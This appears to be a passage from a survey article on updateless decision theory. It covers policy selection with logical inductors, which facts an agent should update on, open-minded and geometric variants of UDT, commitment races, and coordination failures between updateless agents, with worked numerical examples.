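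Demski also considered whether a policy-selection agent would want to rewrite itself. Suppose it chooses one policy for a whole sequence of decisions. If that policy came to favour another that runs about as fast, it could use the inductor to predict what the other policy would do and then do the same, without any rewriting. Demski thought a theorem to this effect was likely but might not be satisfying, because the agent would be bound by a choice it made when it knew little. It would be preferable for the agent to keep thinking about which policy to use and still remain consistent.

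Agents "tile" if they keep their properties as they change or build successors. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* says its author knew of no theorem that UDT agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for several versions of UDT. Its agents maximise expected utility, which avoids an obstacle that Löb's theorem poses for agents that must prove their actions acceptable.

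### Which day to choose

Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick", mainly because it doesn't determine f. The agent should choose its policy after the prices have become sensible but before they include information the agent ought to ignore. In the Newcomb example above, any day well before day 1,224 is early enough. If a mugging uses a digit the market calculates on day 15, the agent must choose before then, when the prices might still be absurd, because the theorems about logical inductors guarantee little about any single day.

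Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings and weak predictors at the beginning, and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs are too poor for it to recognise these problems or work out a sensible response.

Richard Ngo suggested using a still earlier day, f(f(n)), to determine how the agent uses the prices of day f(n). Those prices would in turn determine how it uses the prices of day n. If f is the base-2 logarithm and n = 1,500,000, the three days are 4, 20 and 1,500,000.

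By day 20, the prices show that the digit the market calculates on day 15 is even, so an agent that chooses its policy on day 20 refuses to pay. On day 4 the parity is still uncertain, and if that day's prices are good enough, the three-stage agent can arrange to pay regardless of what the prices show on day 20. The extra stage therefore helps with this digit, but not with one that the market calculates on day 3. It also bases the policy for every other decision on the day 4 prices, even where the day 20 prices would have led to a better policy. The theorist still has to choose f, which now determines two early days instead of one.

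Martín Soto made the same objection in reply to Ngo, that more stages protect better against learning too much but also lead to more silly decisions by the earliest stage. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argues that the difficulty returns at every level. If the procedure that decides which information to use depends on all the information, the agent has already lost the advantage of ignoring some of it. If the procedure doesn't depend on the information, the agent commits itself based on its earlier beliefs, which may be bad.

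Soto's argument counts against a rule that finds the right stage in every problem. Some choice of f might still do well in the problems an agent is likely to meet, and Soto accepts that experience could favour one. Demski has a further reason to doubt that any single stage is correct. A theorist outside the problem can substitute different agents and compare their payoffs, but an agent inside it can make a similar comparison only by going back to a stage when its choice was still open, and the comparison differs from stage to stage.

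Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better in principle to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. An agent may give control to beings that people do not think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it learns too much. *Doubts about Updatelessness* suggests a criterion based on facts instead of time, in which the agent should choose its policy only after learning everything that stays the same in the predictor's hypothetical case.

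## Which facts an updateless agent should update on

Appel's criterion separates the facts an agent should learn before it chooses a policy from those it should ignore. Martín Soto doubts that anyone can separate them without relying on the agent's own beliefs. In 2024 Soto described the difficulty as a trade-off. An agent that learns a fact can use it later, perhaps in ways it didn't foresee. But once its choices depend on that fact, it stops cooperating with the version of itself that would have learned the opposite, and it loses whatever it could have gained by committing before it learned the fact.

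Suppose an agent expects to meet either Nesov's Omega or the stranger described earlier, whose bet on the same digit of pi wins $3 if the digit is even and loses $1 if it is odd. The agent can calculate the digit now, but it will then act on the result whichever of them it meets. Knowing the digit raises the value of the bet from $1 to $1.50 but lowers the value of the mugging from $4,950 to nothing. So the agent should calculate the digit only if it considers the bet more than 9,900 times as likely as the mugging. Two agents with different expectations about whom they will meet could reasonably make opposite choices.

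A better policy is to use the digit in the bet and ignore it in the mugging, as a policy-selection agent does. Soto agrees that this works when the agent knows in advance where the digit will be useful. For example, if the digit is only useful for answering a quiz show question, the agent can commit to calculating it when the host asks, answering, and then forgetting it. Usually, though, an agent doesn't know which situations it will face, which facts would help in them, or even which facts there are to learn.

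Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never has a reason to avoid information unless somebody punishes it for learning something. On this view, learning just means responding to news as the agent's past self would have wanted, so the agent can learn everything and still keep to its plan. That is right if the past self had a view about every possible piece of news. Soto worries about possibilities the past self never considered, because it can't have wanted any particular response to them.

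Agents can also update on some facts and not others, and they can't always be ranked by how updateless they are. An agent that updates on coin flips but not on digits of pi is neither more nor less updateless than one that does the reverse. Soto thinks an agent might learn from experience which areas are usually safe to investigate. But its conclusion would be one more belief, and an agent with a different prior might reach a different conclusion.

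### A clue that stays the same

*Doubts about Updatelessness* supports its criterion with an example in which a process generates two bits. The first bit, the clue, is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the second matches it 75% of the time. If the second bit is 0, a predictor asks the agent for $1. If the second bit is 1, the predictor gives the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid on a 0. Appel lets the agent look at the clue before choosing a policy.

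An agent that never looks and always pays can expect

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

Now suppose it looks. If the clue is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If the clue is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so the agent refuses. Since each clue is equally likely, looking first yields

0.5 × $1.25 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.625.

This assumes that when the predictor imagines the second bit as 0, it leaves the clue as it really was. Suppose instead that the predictor always imagines both bits as 0. An agent that has seen a 1 then has no reason to pay, because the predictor only considers what it would do after a 0. An agent that has seen a 0 still expects to lose 25 cents on average by paying. So an agent that updates on the clue always refuses and gets nothing. An agent that chooses its policy before looking does better by paying only when the clue is 0. It receives $2 whenever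 the second bit is 1, and pays $1 when both bits are 0, for an average of 0.5 × $2 − 0.375 × $1 = $0.625.

The general result resembles the standard theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. Let x stand for the facts that stay the same in the predictor's hypothetical case, and let V(π, x) be the expected payoff of policy π when those facts are x. Then

Σ P(x) · max V(π, x) ≥ max Σ P(x) · V(π, x),

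where each maximum is over policies. On the left, the agent learns x and then chooses a policy. On the right, it has to choose one policy for every x. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that knows x can still choose the policy it would have chosen without knowing it.

The proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't quite cover a logical inductor. With a digit of pi, it is also unclear which facts stay fixed, because that depends on how much of mathematics the predictor alters. An agent can use the criterion only when it knows its predictor's method. If the agent may later meet two predictors, one that keeps a fact fixed and one that varies it, the agent must again weigh the two possibilities by their probability.

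### Adding up the effects of a choice

Appel's sequence of posts *UDT1.01* adapts updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. An agent can list the observations it expects and plan a response to each, such as "if Omega asks, pay". But to choose good responses, it has to calculate things like how its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war. The results of these calculations also influence what it does, and the list has no entries for them. If the agent adds entries, it needs more calculations to fill them in, so no agent can plan for everything it will learn. Appel instead asks only that an agent use its unplanned discoveries without doing worse than if it had followed a fixed plan.

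Even a fixed plan is hard to evaluate, because what happens in one situation may depend on what the agent would do in all the others. An agent that makes five choices in a row, with two possible actions and two possible observations each time, can face 31 situations, so it has 2³¹ policies, or about two billion. Appel estimates that a full description of how the world responds to every policy takes about 275 billion numbers. This figure grows doubly exponentially with the number of choices.

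Appel therefore assumes that the effects of separate changes to a policy add up. Changing what the agent does in one situation then has the same effect on the probability of any earlier or later observation, whatever the agent does elsewhere. This holds exactly in few worlds, but it nearly holds in most of them for small departures from a default policy, just as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. The description then only has to cover how each situation affects each of the others. Its size now grows exponentially, and the five-step example needs about 4,096 numbers.

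An agent can store even less by recording how much an action helps but not why. For instance, it may find that keeping secrets tends to help without knowing which situations make it helpful. The example then needs about 64 numbers, but the count still grows exponentially. To do better, the agent would have to group similar situations, and Appel does not know a principled way to do so.

Payoffs may fail to add up even when probabilities do. In Appel's "surprise game", an agent can take a safe payoff of 0.5 or fight a monster, which yields 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The chance that the monster is prepared equals the agent's own probability p of fighting, so the expected payoff is

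0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

This is highest at p = ¼, where it equals 9/16. An agent can find this probability without comparing whole policies. It estimates its own probability of fighting and fights if a slight increase would help, so it fights when its estimate is below ¼ and plays safe when it is above. If its estimates are accurate, they settle near ¼. In a more complicated problem, the same method may settle on a policy that no small change can improve, even though a very different policy would be better.

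UDT1.01 applies this method to the agent's actual choices. The terms that decide an action fall into four groups:

- effects on the future, which the agent judges by its current beliefs;
- effects on the past, including the chance that the present situation arises at all, which it judges by the beliefs of the earlier self whose prospects the action affects;
- effects on other branches, which it judges by the beliefs of its most recent self that didn't yet know which branch it would be in;
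- a correction for mistakes that the earlier self expected the later one to make, such as overlooking the special power of an early commitment.

In counterfactual mugging, the loss of $100 is an effect on the future. The $10,000 is in another branch, so the agent evaluates it using the beliefs it held just before it learned how the coin landed. It doesn't use the beliefs its other self would have had, because a self in another branch could not have committed the present self to a choice.

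None of these terms is an absolute rule. An agent may have promised itself to keep a policy even if a life would be lost, and then find that breaking the policy would save the world. If its earlier self never expected stakes that high, the effects on the future can outweigh the promise.

### When old possibilities keep control

An agent that defers this much to its past selves may have to keep acting on their mistakes. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives the example of a prior that assigns a 50% chance to being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy would refuse a counterfactual mugging. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth refuses to pay Omega, no matter how much evidence it has that Lizard World isn't real. As Demski observes, an agent needs a broad prior to learn which world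 it is in, and a broad prior is likely to include many worlds of this kind.

Appel's influence measure lets us gauge how serious this is. It records how much a change of action in one situation would alter the probabilities in another. Let m(s) be the influence of situation s on the agent's first observation, and μ(s) the probability of reaching s. As a rule of thumb, the agent should choose its action in s by the action's ordinary consequences when μ(s) is much larger than m(s), and by its influence on the first observation when m(s) is larger. Suppose the agent reaches s with a probability of 1%. If its action there changes the first observation's probability by 3 percentage points, that influence should decide what it does. If the change is only 0.01 percentage points, the agent can go by the ordinary consequences.

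Appel can then state what it would mean to outgrow a bad early commitment. If hᵢ is the agent's situation after i observations, the average of

m(hᵢ) ÷ μ(hᵢ)

over the first n situations should approach zero as n grows, and the same should hold for the influence on any other early situation. The agent may still defer to its early self now and then, but it does so in a shrinking share of its decisions.

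A world that rewards one exact policy and severely punishes every departure from it violates this condition, because the influence stays high everywhere. An agent that believes it may be in such a world can never safely test that belief. But if effects add up exactly and predicted probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, the total influence on any one situation is limited. The agent can then expect to defer to a given early self only about once, though it might defer much more often in a history it considered very improbable.

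Demski has an imaginary critic raise the main objection to such limits. If real worlds can contain a mugging that repeats forever on the same coin, the critic argues, a prior that excludes it is mistaken. The other obvious remedy is for the agent to eventually update on every fact. It would then escape the lizards and stop paying in the repeated mugging, but this would bring back the conflict between earlier and later selves that a fixed prior is meant to prevent. Demski does not insist that rationality requires eventual updating, and uses the idea mainly to show that people who apply UDT tacitly assume the agent has already learned what problem it is in.

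UDT1.01 doesn't fully resolve this conflict. Appel proves that, in any situation the agent can list in advance, giving slightly more weight to UDT1.01 helps at least as much as giving it to any other procedure, by the agent's own estimates. The proof needs assumptions Appel calls "concerningly strong", and a logical inductor doesn't yet fit into the theory as the source of the estimates. Soto noted that Appel's results, then unpublished, assume there isn't too much information an agent would be worse off for learning. This assumption makes the trade-off rarer but doesn't remove it.

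### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An agent may also commit itself before it has thought of an important possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), when an open-minded agent thinks of a new hypothesis, it asks what prior it should have started with, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the best policy under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions. A closed-minded agent keeps to its original policy, which may have no instructions for the new situation.

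Their main example is a version of chicken. Alice plays against a driver who can predict her policy and chooses the best response to it. She gets 0 if she goes straight and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor will swerve if he foresees that she will go straight whatever happens, but he will go straight if he foresees that she will swerve in response. Alice can think of no other kind of opponent, so she plans to go straight whatever happens.

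She then sees the other driver going straight, and it occurs to her that he may be a "crazy" type who does so whatever her policy is. Let c be the probability she should have given this type at the beginning. By the revised prior, her options are worth:

- −10c if she always goes straight, since she then crashes only into a crazy driver;
- −1 if she swerves when the other driver goes straight, since both types will then go straight.

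She should therefore swerve if c is above 1/10. If she thinks she should have given the two types equal chances, going straight is worth −5, so she swerves. If she thinks c should have been 5%, going straight is worth −0.5, so she keeps going, even though she can see the other car coming. An ordinary updating agent would swerve at any value of c, because it would compare only a crash with a retreat. An open-minded agent changes her prior when a new hypothesis occurs to her, but she does not have to condition on what she sees.

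A normal predictor can exploit this if Alice will settle on a value of c above 1/10. The predictor foresees this and goes straight to make her think of a crazy driver, after which she swerves. She gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 from the same predictor. Macé and colleagues therefore define a second version, in which the agent doesn't revise its policy if doing so would make it exploitable. In this version Alice always goes straight, with an expected loss of 5 by her revised prior when c is ½. They show that no version can always be both unexploitable and optimal by the revised prior. They prefer the optimal one, which seems reasonable as long as the agent trusts the revised prior more than the one it replaced.

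They leave open how an agent should choose a prior for each new list of hypotheses. One popular rule keeps the relative odds of the old hypotheses the same, but a new hypothesis can be a reason to reconsider those odds. They also set aside uncertainty about mathematics. An open-minded agent might still choose to become closed-minded, for example if other agents find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate and therefore respond to it better.

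Demski's entry on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) uses the name for any theory that allows some changes in the agent's probabilities short of a full update on the evidence. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives a further reason to want such a theory. Suppose people build a machine to act on the human prior, and have narrowed that prior down to two candidates. They can't tell which is right, but the machine will be able to. If it didn't update on the answer, it might keep making compromises with the wrong candidate, with results that are catastrophic according to the right one. Demski thinks people are in much the same position as the machine, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

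### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns this idea into a formula. Its example is a superintelligent machine that must learn what people value. The machine's builders know that people value either rainbows or puppies, and give each a 50% chance. If people value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100. If they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make. Anything else is worth nothing. The machine will know which people value within three seconds of being switched on.

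In the first version, people care only about what the machine makes in their own world. The updateless policy therefore has the machine make whatever the people in its world value, as it would if it had updated. The expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95.

In the second version, people who value puppies want them just as strongly in the world where people value rainbows as in their own, and the rainbow-lovers want rainbows in both worlds too. Appel called such values "nosy neighbors". The post gives an ordinary way for them to arise. Mathematics contains descriptions of other possible worlds, so anyone who cares about what happens in a mathematical structure itself, and not just in physical copies of it, has values that extend beyond their own world.

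| Policy | Expected value, own world only | Expected value, nosy neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

With nosy neighbors, the updateless machine makes rainbows whatever it learns. If it learns that people value puppies, it still makes rainbows, so they get nothing they want.

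Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. It starts from a default policy π_b, which is what an updating agent would do, and looks for a policy that improves on the default for every hypothesis. If u is utility and Hᵢ is the ith hypothesis, it chooses the policy π that maximises the product

Π [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)].

Each factor in the product is what one hypothesis gains over the default. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing the benefits of an agreement. Demski also gives a weighted version, which raises each factor to the power P(Hᵢ), the probability of the hypothesis. Splitting a hypothesis into two identical halves makes its gain count twice in the plain product, but its total effect stays the same in the weighted version.

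In the second version of the example, the default is to make what people value, which is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Making rainbows everywhere adds 100 under the first and subtracts 90 under the second, so the product of the two changes is −9,000. No policy can do better under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other. The highest possible product is zero, and the default achieves it.

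The formula offers larger gains when the two sides have something to trade. Suppose the machine can make either 100 rainbows or 300 puppies in the rainbow world, and either 300 rainbows or 100 puppies in the puppy world, and that each is worth one unit to those who value it, in whichever world it exists. The default gives each hypothesis 100. If the machine instead makes puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, which an updating machine would not do, each hypothesis gets 300, and the product of the gains is 200 × 200 = 40,000.

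The chosen policy also maximises expected utility under some prior, though usually not the one the agent started with. Demski calls the prior implied by the bargain "fair" and the original one "honest". An agent using the fair prior is still updateless, but it never ignores a hypothesis completely, the way the machine did when it used the honest prior and made rainbows for puppy-lovers.

One reader objected that the all-rainbow policy is correct. If people care about both worlds equally whichever values they have, it doesn't matter which world they are in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the 50–50 split describes what people want, but not if it describes their uncertainty about a single set of true values. In that case, they know that Geometric UDT serves their true values better than a machine that may ignore those values. This reply doesn't work for rainbow-lovers,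 who would get 200 from the all-rainbow policy and only 100 from the default. The formula guarantees that nobody's true values fare worse than under updating, but in this example it lowers expected value by 5 units. Another reader suggested telling the machine to care only about the world it is in. That would remove the problem, but Demski thinks human values may really be nosy.

The formula has a known flaw when two hypotheses rank all outcomes in opposite orders, because any gain for one is then a loss for the other. A policy that benefits all the other hypotheses can at best leave these two with no gain or loss, so their factors are zero and so is the product. The agent then has no reason to prefer this policy to the default. If every hypothesis on the list has an opposite, as Demski expects when a machine-learning system supplies a very broad list, no policy can improve on the default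 for all of them. Demski suggests bargaining only among a coalition of hypotheses that is very likely to include the true one, but doesn't explain how to select it. A commenter found the simpler error that two losses multiply to a positive number. The usual remedy is to allow only policies under which no hypothesis loses.

In counterfactual mugging, whether the agent pays depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under heads and loses $100 under tails. Nothing offsets the loss under tails, so there is no bargain between the hypotheses and the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both outcomes of the toss, paying gains $4,950 on average and the agent pays. The theorist's choice of how to divide the prior therefore determines which facts the agent effectively updates on.

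### Whether updating theories answer a different question

Some theorists think there is no conflict to resolve. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, holds that a causal decision theorist can call defecting the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and still say that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Cole Wyeth's *Action Theory Is Not Policy Theory Is Not Agent Theory* distinguishes three theories, which cover the best action, the best policy when the environment may read that policy, and how to build a physical agent with limited computing power. Demski reports that Daniel Herrmann takes a similar view in conversation. If they are right, an agent that has seen the coin should update on everything when it asks what to do now, but on nothing when it asks what policy would have been best.

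Demski (2026) argues against this division in *Coherent Care*. Many philosophers describe a decision problem by an agent's beliefs, desires and available actions at one moment, which Demski calls a decision-point. A decision procedure is a function from decision-points to actions. In Demski's sense, a decision problem takes a whole decision procedure and returns what happens to an agent that uses it. The problem may call the procedure at several decision-points, but it has no access to the procedure's source code.

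This definition lets us ask whether an agent could face the problem as described. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent believes that smoking is evidence of a lesion. But causal decision theorists smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so among them smoking is not evidence of it. The problem therefore gives the causal agent beliefs that are false of agents like itself, and Demski thinks it is unfair to judge a theory by how it handles such beliefs.

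Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs the problem supplies match what happens when an agent uses that procedure, and defines this in two ways. For example, in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, Omega fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. An agent that would take both never sees a full large box, but Omega still has to consider what the agent would do if it saw one.

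- *Observation calibration* requires the agent's beliefs to match the true probabilities given what it observes. It makes no demand when the observation never occurs, so Omega may imagine the agent in front of a full box.
- *Subjective-state calibration* also counts the occasions on which Omega only imagines the agent. An agent that seems to see a full box must then give the right probability to being imaginary. Such an agent can update and still leave the small box, because its choice may be what makes Omega fill the real one.

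Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to allow more decision problems. If we accept it and judge procedures by their average payoff over the whole problem, the updateless choice is best in both the transparent boxes problem and counterfactual mugging. On this view, the updating theories give a worse answer to the same question.

Both premises can be disputed. Demski concedes that the two kinds of calibration may cover the same problems. And MacAskill could agree that one-boxers have the better procedure on average but deny that this makes one-boxing the better act. David Lewis would also have resisted the demand for calibration, because he thought decision theory should advise partly rational agents too, including those who don't know how they decide. Demski answers that a designer has no reason to build an agent with that defect.

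The reply that bears most directly on MacAskill's view concerns what an agent is. An agent's decisions serve a common purpose, much as an animal's features suit the way it lives, so good advice should not set one decision against another. This still allows updating, because the purpose may depend on facts the agent doesn't yet know. Someone who cares only about the real world can treat how Omega's coin lands as part of what determines their aims, and may then refuse to pay without working against themselves. In Demski's sketch, an agent that treats every fact this way updates on everything, and one that is certain of its aims updates on nothing. Demski says the details are not worked out.

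*Coherent Care* also acknowledges a difficulty that only updateless agents face. UDT defines a best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but not one that is best for all of them. An evidential agent needs only its current beliefs and options, and a causal agent needs causal information as well. An updateless agent also needs the prior from before its observations, which the problem doesn't supply. According to Demski, one of the main philosophical questions for defenders of UDT is what this prior is in real life, including which mathematical truths it should contain. One possible answer is to store the prior alongside the agent's current beliefs and let both change, which would be another form of open-mindedness.

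## Why several updateless agents fail to coordinate

An updateless agent needs a prior from before its observations. The choice of prior hardly matters when the agent coordinates with its own copies, because they all have the same one. Two agents that started from different priors lack this shared basis for coordination. Either could study the other to learn its prior, but an updateless agent is supposed to choose its policy before it acts on that kind of knowledge.

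### Copies and near-copies

In Dai's example, two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, win if they pick different letters. The policies "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are equally good, but copies running UDT 1.1 break the tie the same way because they run the same code.

A reader of Dai's post changed the labels to show how much the result depends on the agents' code. Suppose Omega gives one agent a spade and the other a club, and the agents have the same goals but different programs. Both adopt the sensible rule that whoever holds the first symbol picks A and the other picks B. The agent with the spade sorts the suits alphabetically, while the agent with the club uses the ranking in bridge, where spades come first. Each therefore thinks it is second and picks B, so they win nothing, although neither has made a mistake.

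Shared goals help updateless agents coordinate but don't guarantee that they will. Suppose Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons. If both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they get nothing. Slepnev has pointed out that when all the players want the same thing, the policy that is best for everyone is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by departing from it alone. But both pressing button 1 is a Nash equilibrium too. Alice should press button 2 only if she thinks the probability that Bob will is more than one in three, and the definition of UDT doesn't provide that probability.

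The letters made Dai doubt that logical connections could generally lead agents with different code and different goals to a fair outcome, since even the connection between identical copies wasn't always enough for UDT 1.0.

### The other agent's unfinished calculation

When an updateless agent meets another agent, the expected utility of a policy f becomes

EU(f) = Σ P(g | f) · U(f, g),

where the sum runs over the policies g that the other agent might have, U(f, g) is the payoff when f meets g, and P(g | f) is the prior probability of g if the agent itself has f. Against a copy, g is certain to equal f, so the sum reduces to U(f, f) and the agent only has to find the policy that does best against itself.

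Suppose the other agent is also updateless but has its own prior P′ and its own utility function U′. It chooses the g that maximises

Σ P′(f | g) · U′(g, f).

To predict g, the first agent has to know what the second expects f to be, but the first agent is still choosing f. If each runs a full simulation of the other, neither simulation ends. If the agents cut the simulations short, they have to guess from early beliefs, which logical induction does little to constrain.

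Demski gave the fullest statement of the problem in 2019, comparing it to asking people to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper without peeking. Agents that follow other decision theories may also have to choose at the same moment, but they can use what they have learned about each other. An updateless agent must decide in advance how it will respond to anything it learns. It can choose a policy of adapting to the other agent, but the other agent may exploit this.

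### Two early commitments in chicken

In chicken, suppose the drivers' payoffs are as follows, with the first driver's payoff given first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

As in the version from Macé and colleagues, an updateless agent does best to commit to going straight if its opponent can work out its policy and will adapt to it. The opponent then swerves and the agent gets 1, whereas it would get −1 if its policy were to swerve.

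Now suppose both drivers are updateless. Each gives probability q to the other being an opponent of the adaptable kind, and 1 − q to the other going straight regardless. Going straight is then worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−10) = 11q − 10.

Swerving and watching before responding are each worth −1, since both kinds of opponent go straight against a driver who will yield. Going straight is better if q is above 9/11, or about 82%. If both agents put q at 95%, each expects 0.45 from going straight, so both go straight and get −10.

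Neither agent has miscalculated, and each agent's prior would have led to a good result against an adaptable opponent. An updating agent that saw the other car coming straight at it would have swerved and lost only 1.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this as a contest to commit first. One agent is ahead of another if the second has learned of the first's commitment, by simulation or reasoning, by the time it makes its own choice, regardless of clock time. Kokotajlo is concerned with agents that look only at the expected consequences of each option and ignore how the options arose. They are "bullies" because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to any credible threat. Whichever of them commits first can largely control the rest. Becoming updateless amounts to making a great many commitments at once, so such agents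 have a strong incentive to do it early. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that people can't bind themselves so firmly.

Even commitments that aren't greedy can cause conflict. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two machines each resolve to punish bullies. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other machine uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. When the machines meet many years later, they go to war.

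The two standards can conflict. Suppose the second machine can have 100 units as long as the first takes no more than 50, but loses 2 units for every further unit the first takes, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives 50 to the first and 100 to the second, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 67. If the first machine insists on 67 and the second on 100, no division will satisfy both, although each asks only for what one of the two standards of fairness would give it.

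Even capable agents that see this coming may not think for longer before committing. Kokotajlo compares their position to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or take the larger share of a growing pot. Both do better if they keep passing for a long time, but each wants to take the money just before the other does. Similarly, all the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit a little sooner than the rest.

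Demski describes the same pressure on updateless agents. They want to be able to move first in every game, but this conflicts with their wish to know how everyone else's behaviour would depend on theirs. In chicken, a driver has two actions, but there are four rules for responding to the other driver's action and 16 for responding to the other driver's rule. At the next level there are 65,536. To get ahead of the others, an agent must make this harder decision in less time, and in a way simple enough for them to predict. Demski calls the result a race to make "the most uninformed decision". The human wins $9 in the number-writing game described earlier for the same reason, since the agent knows her number when it chooses its own.

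A commitment has no effect on someone who never learns of it, so a driver who fears that the other will throw out the steering wheel can put on a blindfold. If both wear blindfolds, neither gains by throwing out the wheel. Kokotajlo replies that wearing a blindfold is itself a commitment, because the driver will then act on prior beliefs whatever the other does. The blindfold also blocks sight in only one direction, since the other driver can still see the person wearing it. Two blindfolded drivers who each expect the other to swerve will still crash.

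### How players arrive at an equilibrium

Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In a third, each driver goes straight with a probability of 1 in 10, so the other expects −0.1 from either action and has no reason to change. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the drivers should expect. This is the problem of equilibrium selection, and Demski argues that UDT is poorly suited to solving it.

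In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they play the game many times, in reality or in their imagination. In fictitious play, for instance, each player keeps a record of what the other has done and makes the best reply to it. In the game above, a driver goes straight as long as the other has gone straight in fewer than a tenth of the recorded rounds, and swerves if the share is higher. If the two records start out different enough, one driver settles on going straight and the other on swerving. But the drivers reach this outcome by changing their behaviour in response to the record, so they are updating, at least on the results of imagined games.

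Learning of this kind often leads to correlated equilibria, in which the players act on a common signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. In chicken, a signal for one driver to stop and the other to go would suit both. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the signal is, so these methods lead to mutual defection.

Real repetition makes cooperation possible, since players can punish a defector in later rounds. But according to the folk theorems, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium of a long repeated game if each player gets more than the others could hold them to, and some of these patterns are very bad for everyone. Demski compares the change to turning the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where, as in the game with the buttons, the best outcome is stable but so is a worse one. Learning how to play once by imagining many rounds is also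 odd, because an agent that takes the imagined rounds seriously may start acting in one round to influence others.

Demski doesn't claim to have proved that agents can't coordinate without learning. Some methods bring them to an equilibrium without it, but these methods seem artificial. Demski still thinks it wise to be updateless about ordinary observations, and suspects that only the results of reasoning have to be an exception. That leaves a problem, since Demski also expects no clean division between uncertainty about observations and uncertainty about the results of reasoning.

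### The paperclip and staple machines

In Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, the millionth digit of pi determines which of two agents, a paperclip machine or a staple machine, controls the universe and what the universe can produce.

| Digit | In control | If it keeps control | If it hands over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip machine | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10²⁰ staples |
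| Even | Staple machine | 10¹⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

The digit is odd in Dai's story. Before either machine has calculated it, each can assign each parity a probability of ½ and compare policies for the case in which it has control.

| Policies | Expected paperclips | Expected staples |
|---|---|---|
| Both hand over | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Both keep | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Only the paperclip machine hands over | 0 | 5 × 10¹⁹ + 5 × 10⁹ |
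| Only the staple machine hands over | 5 × 10¹⁹ + 5 × 10⁹ | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each machine gets 5 × 10⁹ more by keeping control, whatever the other does, but each does ten billion times better if both hand over control than if both keep it. If they could sign a binding agreement at this point, they should.

As described earlier, the machine in control gains nothing by swapping once the digit is known. The bargain can fail even if only one machine has calculated the digit. Suppose the paperclip machine knows the digit, and the staple machine doesn't but knows that the paperclip machine does. The paperclip machine will sign the agreement only if the digit is even, because it would gain control if the digit is even and give it up otherwise. The staple machine can therefore infer from a signature that the digit is even and that it would lose control, so it should refuse to sign.

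Incomplete evidence about the digit is much less of an obstacle to the agreement than calculating the digit. If the staple machine will keep its side, the paperclip machine benefits from the agreement as long as it gives an even digit a probability above about one in ten billion. It would therefore still sign if it had strong but incomplete evidence that the digit was odd, but not if it had finished the calculation and found that it was.

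The discussion under Dai's post was about whether the paperclip machine should hand over control after it knows the digit. One participant argued that it shouldn't, because agents that coordinate may use anything they both know. Here both know that the digit is odd, so they should ignore the even case. Dai asked what the machine would do if Omega described the situation before the machine could calculate the digit and offered to let it rewrite itself. It would then seem right to become a machine that later hands over control. UDT 1 would accept the offer, and UDT 2 would hand over control without being rewritten. The participant changed sides several times and ended up unsure how to approach such decisions, and Dai admitted to being confused too. The problem reminded them of agent simulates predictor, in which the agent also does badly because it takes too much information into account, though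 Dai thought the right answer was clearer there.

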